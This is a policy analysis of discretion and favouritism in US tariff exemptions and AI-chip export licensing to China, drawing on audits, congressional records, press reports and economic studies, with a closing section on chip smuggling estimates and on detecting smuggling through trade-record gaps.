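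The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that importers had paid almost $71 billion in China tariffs by the end of 2020 and avoided about $14 billion through exemptions. According to GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2021), the Office of the US Trade Representative denied about 46,000 of some 53,000 exemption requests. The 7,000 or so it granted therefore saved about $2 million each on average.

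### How a steel request became a decision

GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020) sets out the steps:

1. A US firm that uses the metal files a separate request for each product, giving its dimensions, chemical composition, quantity and country of origin.
2. Customs officers check that the description matches the tariff code, mostly by computer, and BIS checks that the form is complete. If either check fails, BIS rejects the request and the firm has to start again.
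3. BIS posts the request online. American steel and aluminium producers can object if they can make the product, or a substitute, within eight weeks.
4. The applicant can answer the objection, and the objector can reply.
5. If anyone has objected, another Commerce Department agency, the International Trade Administration (ITA), assesses whether American producers can meet the need and recommends a decision.
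6. BIS decides and publishes a short memorandum.

BIS approved 82 percent of the exclusion requests that drew no objection and 16 percent of those that did, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021). BIS and ITA replied that the gap showed the tariffs were working, because each objection came from an American manufacturer able to supply the product. That argument holds only if the objectors' claims were true, and ITA relied mainly on those claims without verifying them. One applicant told the auditors that after BIS denied its request, it asked the objector for a price, got no answer and paid the tariff.

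A steel producer gains when a tariff exemption is denied, even if it never fills the buyer's order, because the tariff keeps its competitor's metal expensive. American buyers of AI chips would have a similar motive if BIS let them object to H200 exports on the ground that the sales would reduce their own supply.

### What the auditors found

The inspector general's staff examined 115 requests that had drawn objections, 100 chosen at random and 15 because ITA had consulted a technical expert. In 47 of them ITA recommended denial although the objector had left out required information or given incomplete answers. In 67 it kept no record of why it had concluded that American producers could supply the product. Two of the requests concerned tinplate, the coated steel used for food cans. ITA recommended denying both while the objector's product was still in trials, and the applicant said it then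 paid more than 40 million dollars in tariffs. The auditors did not extend their counts to requests outside the sample because the cases varied so much.

A senior official at the International Trade Administration (ITA) could change the staff's recommendation without writing down a reason. In one case two experts recommended approval, ITA recommended denial, and its officials could not explain the difference. At the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), anyone with access to the spreadsheets that generated the decisions could have altered them undetected. The auditors found no sign that anyone had done so, and detected no fraud or illegal acts.

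BIS broadly accepted the three recommendations addressed to it, but ITA rejected two of its four. ITA argued that figures on a plant's total capacity are too crude to show whether the plant can fill a particular order, and that letting experts question one side privately would make the process less impartial. The second objection is fair, though the auditors answered that they wanted a formal way to collect missing facts and had not proposed private calls. ITA agreed to explain its reasoning in each recommendation it makes to BIS, which BIS would attach to the published decision.

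Private contact was already common. An earlier alert, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019), examined more than 100 meetings and phone calls between officials and interested parties in the first year. None had an official record of what was discussed. At an objector's request, BIS reconsidered several exemptions it had already approved, although the rules allowed no appeals. The auditors had no evidence that it reversed any of them. Within days of hearing from an objector, BIS also changed a test it used to screen applications, in a way that was likely to lead to more rejections. The auditors found no evidence that applicants knew of the exchange.

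The inspector general concluded only that these events gave the appearance of improper influence. In November 2019 BIS told its staff to record and publish any communication with interested parties about the merits of a request. The auditors did not test whether staff complied.

Decisions were also slow. BIS aimed to finish within 90 days, or 106 if someone objected, but contested requests took 270 days on average and 96 percent of them were late. In November 2019 it had a backlog of 28,000 requests. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's advice to speed up, and in 2020 it exempted some products for all importers, who no longer had to apply for them (GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2021)). Many firms had also asked for more than they needed. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2023) found that importers had used only a small part of the quantities BIS approved. From December 2020 BIS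 made applicants certify that they expected to import the full amount, but it had not checked whether this helped.

USTR's system for Chinese goods gave officials more freedom. They weighed several factors, including whether the product was available outside China and how much harm the tariff would do, and no single factor was decisive. GAO read 16 case files and found that reviewers had handled multiple requests from the same company inconsistently. Another file contained nothing to explain the final decision. Sixteen files are too few to show how common such lapses were. USTR agreed to document its procedures in full.

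### Did political contributions affect approval?

*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether USTR favoured companies that had supported the president's party. The researchers collected all 52,747 applications and kept the 7,015 with complete data from publicly traded companies. USTR approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6 percent.

The economists then measured each company's political spending in the 2016 election cycle. They counted what it spent on lobbying and what its political action committee, a fund that collects money from a company's staff and shareholders, gave to candidates of each party. Their model, called a probit, estimates the probability of approval as

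P = Φ(a + b₁R + b₂D + b₃L + other factors),

where R is contributions to Republicans, D contributions to Democrats and L lobbying, each in dollars per million dollars of the company's assets. Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other factors include the company's size and profits, its industry, the type of product, and stand-ins for USTR's official criteria. The table shows the main results. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely companies differ.

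| Difference between applications | Change in chance of approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation more to Republicans ($6.0 per million of assets) | +3.9 |
| One standard deviation more to Democrats ($1.8 per million) | −3.4 |
| One standard deviation more lobbying ($10.3 per million) | +2.2 |
| Substitute available outside China | −3.3 |
| Finished product instead of a part or material | −1.7 |

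For a company with assets of 7.3 billion dollars, the first row corresponds to about 44,000 dollars and the second to about 13,000. Per dollar, giving to Democrats lowered the chance of approval about three times as much as giving to Republicans raised it. Fotak and colleagues estimate that political spending produced a net 94 of the 1,022 approvals. That figure understates the distortion because it subtracts the approvals that Democratic donors lost from those that Republican donors gained.

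They also conclude that one official criterion, whether a product was strategically important to China, mattered more than politics. They say that USTR virtually never approved such products, but this contradicts their table of averages, where such products make up 62 percent of approvals and only 35 percent of rejections. The estimates for political contributions hardly change when the official criteria are added to the model, so the main finding still holds, but the comparison between politics and the criteria is unreliable.

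### Favouritism or purchase?

Companies do not give to politicians at random, so a link between giving and approval need not mean that one caused the other. Fotak and colleagues used contributions from 2016, before the tariffs were imposed, so that the giving could not have been meant to win exemptions. The fall in affected companies' share prices suggests that investors had not expected the tariffs.

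Republican donors might have won exemptions more often only because they were concentrated in states that the administration wanted to protect from Chinese retaliation, or in industries it favored. To test this, the economists dropped Republican states, compared companies within the same state, removed the industries that gave most to Republicans and controlled for the number of jobs at stake. The results for contributions held each time. The effect of lobbying is much less certain, because it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero when they compared companies within the same state.

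The study's best evidence of favouritism is the penalty for giving to Democrats. Connected companies might also explain their cases better, which could account for the benefit of lobbying, but it is hard to see why giving to Democrats would make a company worse at explaining its case. Democratic donors may still differ in ways the model does not capture, since it groups companies into only 17 industries and products by the first two digits of their tariff code.

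Fotak and colleagues describe the pattern as a quid pro quo, a favour in return for a payment. That description fits the timing poorly, because the 2016 contributions came too early to be payment for an exemption. Officials could have produced the same pattern by rewarding friends and punishing opponents, without any bargain. Companies that gave in 2016 may have kept giving while their applications were pending, but the study did not measure later contributions. It also cannot show who at USTR knew about the donations. Companies that had hired lobbyists with ties to the administration did better, but donors to Trump's inauguration did not.

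The economists ran the same analysis on 14,671 steel and aluminium requests and found no link between political spending and approval. They attribute this to closer oversight of those requests, including by an inspector general. But they looked only at applicants, and objectors requested both the unofficial appeals and the change to the screening test. If BIS was favouring well-connected steel makers, an analysis of applicants' contributions would not detect it. BIS also approved 89 percent of the requests in this sample, which left less room for favouritism.

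Their estimate of what an exemption was worth is much weaker. Share prices rose by about half a percent around an approval, or 51 million dollars for the median company, and from this they put the total gain at about 57 billion dollars. That is four times what GAO estimated all importers saved. The average company filed about 20 applications and USTR announced its decisions in 37 batches, so the same rise in a share price may have been counted for several approvals. The differences between companies are more informative. Approvals raised share prices by 2.2 percent at companies whose donations had leaned less towards Republicans, and did not raise them at the others. Investors seem to have already expected Republican donors to win approval, although this comparison used only 254 approvals and a similar test on rejections was inconclusive.

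### Why the bias was measurable

Fotak and colleagues needed only public records. USTR published the applications, including the company's name, the product and the answers on the form, along with its decisions. US law also requires disclosure of campaign contributions and lobbying, so anyone could link the records.

The published refusals were essential for detecting favouritism. If an agency reveals only that it approved 100 applications and that 60 came from donors to the president's party, the cause could be favouritism, or donors could have filed 60 percent of the applications. If the refusals show that donors filed 300 of 1,000 applications, their approval rate was 20 percent and everyone else's was under 6 percent, a gap that officials would need to explain. BIS keeps its export licence applications confidential, so nobody outside the government can make this comparison for AI chips.

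A public record can be incomplete. Auditors learned of unrecorded meetings at the Commerce Department because they could see internal files, but outsiders could not have. Confidential evidence also weakened the record. In 66 of the 115 contested steel cases, objectors said they had relevant business secrets but gave no public summary of them. BIS denied all 66 exemption requests, and the applicants could not answer evidence they could not see.

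Publicity did not prevent the favouritism either. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Fotak and colleagues conclude that American institutions do not stop an administration from using exemptions to reward supporters and punish opponents. They were still collecting data on the relatively few exemptions granted under President Biden, so they could not say whether his officials behaved differently.

### The tariffs of 2025

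Trump closed the steel and aluminium exemption process to new requests in February 2025, when he tightened those tariffs. In April, Longnecker (2025) sought urgent clearance in *Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collections* for BIS to run an "inclusions" process, through which American producers can ask the government to extend the tariffs to more products. The process was still in use in December, when the National Foreign Trade Council and other trade associations commented on it in a letter, *Information Collection, Inclusions to the Section 232 National Security Adjustments to Imports* (NFTC, 2025).

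Under the old rules, a steel maker could block one importer's request to exempt one product. A successful inclusion raises the cost of that product for every importer, so it is worth more to the producer. Importers cannot apply for an exemption afterwards.

Some of the largest exemptions of 2025 involved no application. On 11 April, nine days after announcing tariffs on most of the world, Trump exempted smartphones, computers and many semiconductors by presidential memorandum. The government published no list of companies that had asked for an exemption and failed to get one. Researchers can compare the exempt products with the taxed ones and look up who makes them, but without the refusals they cannot calculate approval rates for donors and non-donors the way Fotak and colleagues did.

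## US export licences for AI chips, 2025 and 2026

BIS does not publish applications for AI chip licences, although it published requests for exemptions from steel tariffs. Until November 2026, outsiders had to piece together what it had approved from company statements and leaks.

### Who decides a licence

In a letter to the Commerce Department's acting inspector general, House Oversight Democrats (2026) wrote that BIS normally shares each application promptly with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and that career staff, not political appointees, decide whether to grant it. This gives some protection against bribery and favouritism, because an applicant would have to win over officials in several departments.

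Control of licensing at BIS has become more centralised under Jeffrey Kessler, who has run the bureau since 2025. A Bloomberg investigation from spring 2026, republished by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, drew on more than 20 people familiar with the bureau. Several said Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. His predecessors rarely intervened in individual applications, and the regulations define a role for the under secretary, his post, only in appeals. Several also said Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, often demanded the final word. A person familiar with BIS's operations said the account of Lutnick's involvement was false and that closer control by the administration had not caused a backlog.

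When companies complained about delays, Kessler reportedly told them to call him to get a licence approved. Bloomberg reported no allegation that anyone paid for this help, and he may have wanted only to clear the queue. But such a practice makes access to one official valuable, and a company with a large Washington office can get that access more easily than a small exporter.

### Delay and lost staff

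Licences to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. In the 2023 fiscal year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) averaged 38 days across all goods. The comparison is rough because the association collected its figures from members who want faster approvals, and chips may take longer to review than most exports.

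The number of licences BIS processed fell by roughly 25 percent in 2025. A person familiar with its operations attributed this partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. The shutdown lasted 12 percent of the year, so together these could account for the size of the drop (0.85 × 0.88 is about 0.75), but the shutdown began in October and cannot explain the slow first half. Licensing officers were told to suspend all processing shortly after the administration took office, which is a likelier cause. Bloomberg examined photographs of an officer's written procedures, which showed the pause still in effect in March 2025.

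BIS has lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19 percent of its staff. The unit that handles licence applications lost nearly a fifth of its people, including at least 15 licensing officers, and 10 of its 12 most senior posts changed hands. A defender of the bureau said many of those who left were disgruntled workers who did not want to change how they did their jobs. Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 percent for 2026, but most of the new money is for enforcement.

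Delay gives exporters a reason to pay for speed. Suppose a company has 100 million dollars' worth of chips waiting for a licence and pays 10 percent a year to finance them. An extra 38 days costs it about 1 million dollars, so it would gain by paying anything less than that to avoid the delay. Indian importers paid clerks "speed money" for the same reason.

### From refusal to case-by-case review

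BIS long reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could sell there, but the Commerce Department restricted that too in April 2025. In July the department reversed itself. According to S&P Global, Nvidia said the government had assured it, as it was filing its applications, that the licences would be granted. If so, senior officials had made the decision before BIS reviewed the applications.

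In August 2025 Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told two House committees under oath on 2 December 2026 that the administration had expected the payment but Nvidia refused because no regulation or statute required it (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript*, 2026). Nvidia shipped few H20s and paid nothing on them.

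Teter objected that the Export Control Reform Act does not allow the government to charge a fee for considering an export licence and that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, Gooding reports in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*. Both rules would also be obstacles to an auction of export licences. Congress could change the statute, but a court might still treat the winning bid as an export tax.

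On 3 December 2025 Trump met Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, at the White House. Five days later he announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China. BIS put this into a rule on 13 January 2026, which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips no more powerful than the H200 or AMD's MI325X. To qualify, the exporter has to certify several things, which the law firm Mayer Brown lists in Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Some are much easier to check than others:

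| What the exporter certifies | What BIS can check it against |
|---|---|
| The chip is within the performance limits | Tests by an independent laboratory in the United States |
| Computing power shipped to China and Macau is less than 50 percent of that shipped to US customers | Sales records |
| American supply is sufficient, and the exports will delay no US customer and divert no factory capacity | Mainly the exporter's own production plans |
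| No military or other barred user will get access, including remotely | The Chinese buyer's procedures for screening its customers |
| The buyer's remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places are all listed | Names the buyer supplies |
| The buyer's site is secure | A description from the exporter |

The 50 percent limit is the only one that works like a quota. An exporter that ships 1 million H200s to American customers can send just under 500,000 to China, so American customers get at least two-thirds of the combined total. The limit could also distort sales, much as India's capacity rule did. If Nvidia earns 12,500 dollars more on a chip in China than at home, it could afford to discount two chips by up to 6,250 dollars each for American customers, because those two sales would let it ship one more to China.

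The limit leaves officials to decide, under the vaguer tests, which Chinese companies get chips and how many each gets. Shipments of the same chips to China from third countries remain subject to the presumption of denial, according to Yang and Shah (2026), in *BIS's New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips*. They also note that the Biden administration's diffusion rule was still in effect in February 2026, although the government had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. This gives officials more discretion, because exporters cannot tell whether the rule applies.

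### A tariff that takes part of the rent

The day after BIS issued its rule, Trump put a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. Nvidia has these chips made in Taiwan, but the new rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China. The government can therefore tax them as imports when they enter the country. Mayer Brown's lawyers interpreted the tariff as carrying out Trump's promise that the United States would receive 25 percent of H200 sales to China. Nvidia's legal objections to the 15 percent payment apply less directly to a tax on imports.

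The tariff takes part of the quota rent. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips sell for 30,000 dollars each and are worth 50,000 to a buyer. If customs values each chip at its selling price, the tariff is 7,500 dollars, which leaves 12,500 for Nvidia and the buyer to divide. The Treasury collects 750 million dollars, and the rent that companies might lobby for falls from 2 billion to 1.25 billion.

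A fixed rate does not adjust to the size of the rent, however. If the chip were worth only 35,000 dollars to the buyer, the tariff would exceed the 5,000 dollar gap between its value and its price, and there would be no sale. If it were worth 80,000, the companies would keep 42,500 dollars a chip. An auction price would reflect these differences in value. The tariff also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

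The tariff's exemptions create more eligibility decisions. The proclamation exempts chips for US data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI work. It also exempts chips for start-ups, research, repairs and public agencies, and the commerce secretary can add other uses.

### The records Congress released

The Export Control Reform Act normally keeps licence applications secret, but lets the chairmen of certain congressional committees release them. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did so on 19 November 2026. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026.

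A Reuters report, published as Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), gives the buyers the committee named:

| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

These four account for about 31 percent of the approved chips. The committee emphasised that all of them are on the Pentagon's list of companies alleged to work with the Chinese military. But some joined the list only after BIS had approved their licences, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes, citing Bloomberg Law. The BIS summary that Mast released is dated 11 May 2026, and the Pentagon added Alibaba in June. The Alibaba approvals therefore do not show that BIS ignored the list, though it may have ignored the evidence that later put Alibaba on it.

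The decision records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few". Nvidia said its licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD said it complied with US export law.

The 3.4 million figure is also a poor guide to demand, because exporters have little reason to ask for less than they might use. Steel importers, similarly, used only a small part of the exemptions they won. In one application, filed on 19 December 2025, Nvidia asked to send Tencent 445,000 H200s, about three times what BIS eventually approved for Tencent. Under the 50 percent limit, Nvidia and AMD could have shipped everything they asked for only if they had sold nearly 6.9 million of the same chips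 to American customers. The totals don't show whether BIS refused the other 2.6 million chips or had yet to decide.

The approvals cover only 21 applications and two American chipmakers, too few for researchers to test for favouritism as Fotak and colleagues did with tariff exemptions. The records are more useful for checking individual decisions. The committee, citing public reports, described some intermediaries in Nvidia's applications as possible smuggling fronts, and investigators can now ask why BIS accepted or rejected each one.

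### Nvidia's influence on the rules

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported on 1 December 2026 that Teter had helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. He worked partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he is a longtime board member. Sources told CBS that he spoke to government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day.

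The total is hard to confirm. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found that Nvidia itself reported $4.97 million of lobbying in 2025, and that the filings did not account for $3.7 million of the CBS figure. Companies report a single sum for all their lobbying, so even the confirmed part was not all for lobbying on China.

Either figure is tiny compared with what the licences could be worth. The press report *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* put Nvidia's possible AI chip sales to China at up to 50 billion dollars over a year. If the licences added only a tenth of that to Nvidia's profits, since it can sell much of its output elsewhere, the rent would still be 5 billion dollars, and 10.5 million dollars is about 0.2 percent of that. In the contest model, two equal rivals would together spend half the rent. Nvidia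 may have spent so much less partly because it had few rivals for these licences. Lobbying reports also leave out much of what a company puts into influencing a government, including the time of a chief executive who can meet the president.

Nvidia also helped write the licence conditions. Teter testified that Kessler had asked him to help work out terms that Chinese buyers would accept. He sent the buyers a draft and passed their proposed changes back to Washington, according to Evans (2026) in *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*. ByteDance and Alibaba were among the companies he consulted. A congressman asked about a reported Nvidia proposal to require certain customer checks only on purchases of 1 billion dollars or more. Teter said he could not recall the final threshold. He added that more detailed checks on smaller users might have led cloud companies to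 reject the terms.

The conditions were the main safeguard when BIS gave up its presumption of denial, and the parties that gained from weaker conditions helped to draft them. Regulators do often consult the companies they regulate, and a condition no buyer will accept has the same effect as a ban. Teter also knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the H200s had gone, and could not recall whether the licences required any. Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said Teter's testimony raised questions about whether Nvidia had basic systems for complying with export controls, including in its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under federal investigation.

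The administration's influence over Nvidia has also drawn scrutiny. Huang resigned in November 2026 amid questions about a personal relationship, and the board soon reinstated him. Trump then said the board had done "what we wanted them to do", according to PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026). Senior Democrats on two congressional committees had already opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with the company, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. If officials can decide both what a company may export and who runs it, its managers have a strong reason to please them on matters unrelated to chips.

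### The Emirati investment

The most serious conflict-of-interest allegation in chip licensing concerns the United Arab Emirates. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser, is the controlling shareholder of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Four days before Trump took office in January 2025, two of Tahnoon's lieutenants signed a contract to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family helped found. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later.

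In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates signed a preliminary agreement on AI chips. Fifteen Democratic members of Congress wrote in their February 2026 letter to the acting inspector general that Trump had approved the export of 500,000 advanced chips, 100,000 of them directly to G42. This approval was a political commitment, and companies still needed licences. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported the first approvals for Nvidia sales. American intelligence officials had earlier warned that G42's links with Huawei and other Chinese organisations could let the technology reach China's military.

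The evidence for the different parts of the case varies:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A company tied to Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty for 500 million dollars | World Liberty confirmed the transaction |
| Of the first 250 million, about 187 million went to Trump family entities and 31 million to entities linked to Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy | The Democrats' letter, citing press reports |
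| Two G42 executives took seats on World Liberty's five-member board | The Democrats' letter, citing press reports |
| MGX, an Emirati investment firm linked to G42, used World Liberty's digital currency to invest 2 billion dollars in the crypto exchange Binance | Widely reported |
| The investment influenced the chip approvals | Alleged; a World Liberty spokesperson called this "100% false" |
| Trump had a conflict of interest | Alleged; the White House said that his assets are in a trust his children manage and that there are no conflicts |

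Weiss (2026) reports both denials in *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto*. The White House's answer is weak on the narrower charge of a conflict of interest. According to the Democrats' letter, Trump personally owns 70 percent of one of the entities that received the money. If that is right, he gained from the deal no matter who manages the trust. But a conflict of interest does not prove that anyone made a bargain. Tahnoon would have had reason to seek goodwill with an incoming president even if nobody had mentioned chips, and Trump had policy reasons for selling to the Emirates.

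In summer 2026 the Commerce Department let a group of companies operating in the Emirates buy Nvidia's AI chips without a licence. Domino Theory reports that the group included Amazon, Apple and xAI as well as G42. The department cited the Emirates' cooperation during the war with Iran, its steps to protect American technology and its investments in the United States, which the department put at more than 1 trillion dollars. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that G42 was getting licence-free access after Tahnoon had secretly bought his stake.

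Including American companies makes the decision look less like a favour to one investor. But the department's reference to investment shows how hard the decision is to judge. If a government openly rewards foreign investment with access to chips, the same officials will see money going into both American factories and a president's family business, and outsiders can't tell which influenced them.

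Internal records could resolve more of this dispute than outside argument can. The Democrats asked the inspector general who had initiated the licences, whether the decision came from the White House or the Commerce Department, whether career experts had objected, and whether officials had assessed the security risks beforehand. Evidence that staff recommended approval on the merits would greatly weaken the allegation, while evidence that political appointees overruled staff objections would strengthen it without proving a bargain.

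### China's own permits

A Chinese company needs its own government's approval as well as an American licence. In January 2026 Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s, and officials summoned companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. In February regulators began to issue purchase licences for 400,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report cited by Domino Theory. By the summer they were letting some of the country's largest AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, buy a limited number.

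China restricts these purchases to protect its own chip makers, such as Huawei. The Information, a technology news site, reported that buyers could use the H200s only to train AI models and had to keep using Chinese chips for inference (running the trained models to answer users).

When both governments must approve a purchase, a buyer can legally get only the smaller of the two approved amounts. If BIS approves 150,000 chips for a company and Beijing allows it 100,000, the company cannot use the American approval for the other 50,000. The stricter government controls the scarce permission, so its officials are the ones worth influencing. When Beijing is stricter, an exporter gains little by lobbying in Washington.

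China's officials also have wide discretion, since they choose both the companies and the permitted uses. The training-only condition would be difficult to enforce because the same chip can do both training and inference in the same data centre, and inspectors could take bribes in return for favourable findings. Reports of China's scheme contain no evidence of bribery, but the scheme is less open to outside scrutiny than BIS's, and legislators in Beijing are unlikely to publish the applications.

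### The case for discretion

Defenders of case-by-case review argue that it is safer than a formula because buyers differ, whereas a country-wide cap applies equally to a well-guarded data centre run by an American company and a local firm with military customers. Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of BIS's under secretary in Trump's first term, praised Kessler for abandoning the Biden administration's country caps. She said confidential conditions negotiated case by case, as in the agreements with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, were more stringent and had "threaded the needle".

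Secrecy also has a security purpose. If BIS published exactly why it refused a buyer, it might reveal what intelligence agencies knew and show smugglers what to change in their next application. A White House spokesman defended senior officials' closer involvement by saying the government had previously been "rubberstamping" decisions with serious consequences. The Commerce Department has said the January rule adds significant security requirements that applicants must meet before BIS will consider them case by case.

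These arguments are strongest for deciding who is eligible to buy chips and weaker for deciding how to allocate them. Once BIS has cleared several buyers, dividing a limited number of chips among them requires much less secret information, and an announced formula would leave less room for favours. Security also does not require letting political appointees decide without giving reasons. BIS could record every contact with an applicant and every time a senior official overrules staff, and let the inspector general read the file without publishing it.

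Mast's AI Overwatch Act, introduced in December 2025, would require the government to notify Congress 30 days before issuing a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, Russia or several other countries. He compared this to the notice Congress gets of missile sales. Legislators would learn of a questionable approval before the chips left, whereas the approvals that Mast published in November 2026 were at least six months old. The law would also give exporters more people to lobby and make each licence it covers slower. Allies waiting months for ordinary chips would not face this extra delay, because the bill would not apply to them.

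## Smuggling and remote use of restricted AI chips

An American export licence is worth less to a Chinese company that can get computing power without one, either by buying smuggled chips or by renting time on chips in a country that is allowed to import them.

### What a smuggled chip earns

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, which American rules barred from export to China, sold there for up to 3.5 million yuan, or about $489,000. That was about 50 percent more than in the United States, a difference of about $163,000 a server, or $20,000 a chip.

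The premium gives a rough upper limit on how often smugglers expect to lose a shipment. Suppose a smuggler pays p for a server, sells it for v and loses a fraction q of his shipments to seizures. Ignoring his other costs, he breaks even when

(1 − q) × v = p, or q = 1 − p/v.

If a chip sells in China for 1.5 times its American price, a smuggler breaks even when customs officers seize one third of his shipments. He also pays for middlemen and transport and risks prison, so he must expect to lose less than that. If customs officers were seizing half of all shipments, the price in China would have to be at least double the American one for smugglers to break even.

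In September 2024 the Financial Times found small Chinese cloud companies charging about 6 dollars an hour for a server with eight of Nvidia's older A100 chips, while small American ones charged about 10 dollars. At the time, Chinese firms were evidently not short of older chips, some of which had probably reached China before the United States restricted them in 2022. American rents have since risen, so the comparison may no longer hold.

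Estimates of the number of chips smuggled are very uncertain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 CNAS study, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It relied heavily on press reports of individual deals. The Financial Times, using sales contracts, company filings and interviews, estimated that at least 1 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips reached China in three months of 2025. At the server price above, that is about 16,000 chips, or 65,000 a year. This is a minimum, so it is compatible with the CNAS estimate. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products made no economic sense, because it does not service those products.

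### Intermediaries and false buyers

Smugglers typically buy through an intermediary in a permitted country and lie about what the goods are or who will use them. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling after they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The same day, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China.

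In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro. The prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks, and that the defendants misled auditors about where the machines were. Super Micro, which prosecutors did not charge, said the alleged conduct broke its rules. If the allegations are right, and each chip cost $50,000, this one buyer sent China about 10,000 chips, roughly the CNAS study's lowest estimate for all of 2024.

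### Looking for smuggling in trade records

Economists have a way to detect evasion without catching anyone. Every legal shipment leaves two records, one in the exporting country and one in the importing country. Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei, in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), compared what Hong Kong recorded as exports to China with what China recorded as imports from Hong Kong. For each product they calculated

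gap = ln(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − ln(imports recorded by China).

If Hong Kong records 130 million dollars in exports of a product to China and China records only 100 million in imports, the gap, measured as a difference in logarithms, is 0.26. Shipping delays and differences in how clerks classify goods can also cause gaps, so one large gap is weak evidence of tax evasion. But these innocent errors should not be larger for goods with higher taxes. Fisman and Wei found that the gap grew by about 3 percent for each percentage point of Chinese tax, and that some importers were passing off highly taxed goods as similar goods with lower taxes.

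The same economists, with Peter Moustakerski, then examined why so many goods reached China through Hong Kong. *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (2008) found that the share going through Hong Kong was higher for products with higher Chinese tariffs, even though that route had no legal tax advantage. The most likely explanation is that Hong Kong's middlemen were skilled at getting goods past customs.

Export controls, unlike import taxes, give the exporter rather than the importer a reason to lie. Fisman and Wei's 2009 article studied a closer parallel to chip smuggling, the trade in antiques, which many countries forbid people to export. American importers had less reason to hide the antiques, so the United States recorded more arriving than the countries of origin recorded leaving. The gap was larger for more corrupt countries.

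To detect chip smuggling through Malaysia, the useful comparison is between Malaysia's recorded exports to China and China's recorded imports from Malaysia. A shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia would look normal in both countries' records, because the smuggler has nothing to hide until the chips leave Malaysia. The method fails if Chinese importers also misdescribe the goods, which has become more likely since China began restricting Nvidia's chips itself. The customs codes for servers are also broad and include ordinary machines.

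A second approach is to subtract a country's re-exported and installed chips from its imports. In a hypothetical example, Malaysia imports 300,000 chips, re-exports 50,000 and has 200,000 in known data centres, which leaves 50,000 unexplained. But if those data centres actually hold 10 percent more chips than counted, the unexplained number falls to 30,000. Malaysia is building data centres quickly, so an error of that size is easy to make.

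Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025 attributes 18 percent of the company's revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but less than 2 percent to goods shipped there. Multinational companies pay their invoices in Singapore and take delivery elsewhere. The 18 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, although it does mean that Singapore's authorities have jurisdiction over many of the buyers. Trade records cannot reveal Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, because renting moves no goods across a border.

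### Megaspeed

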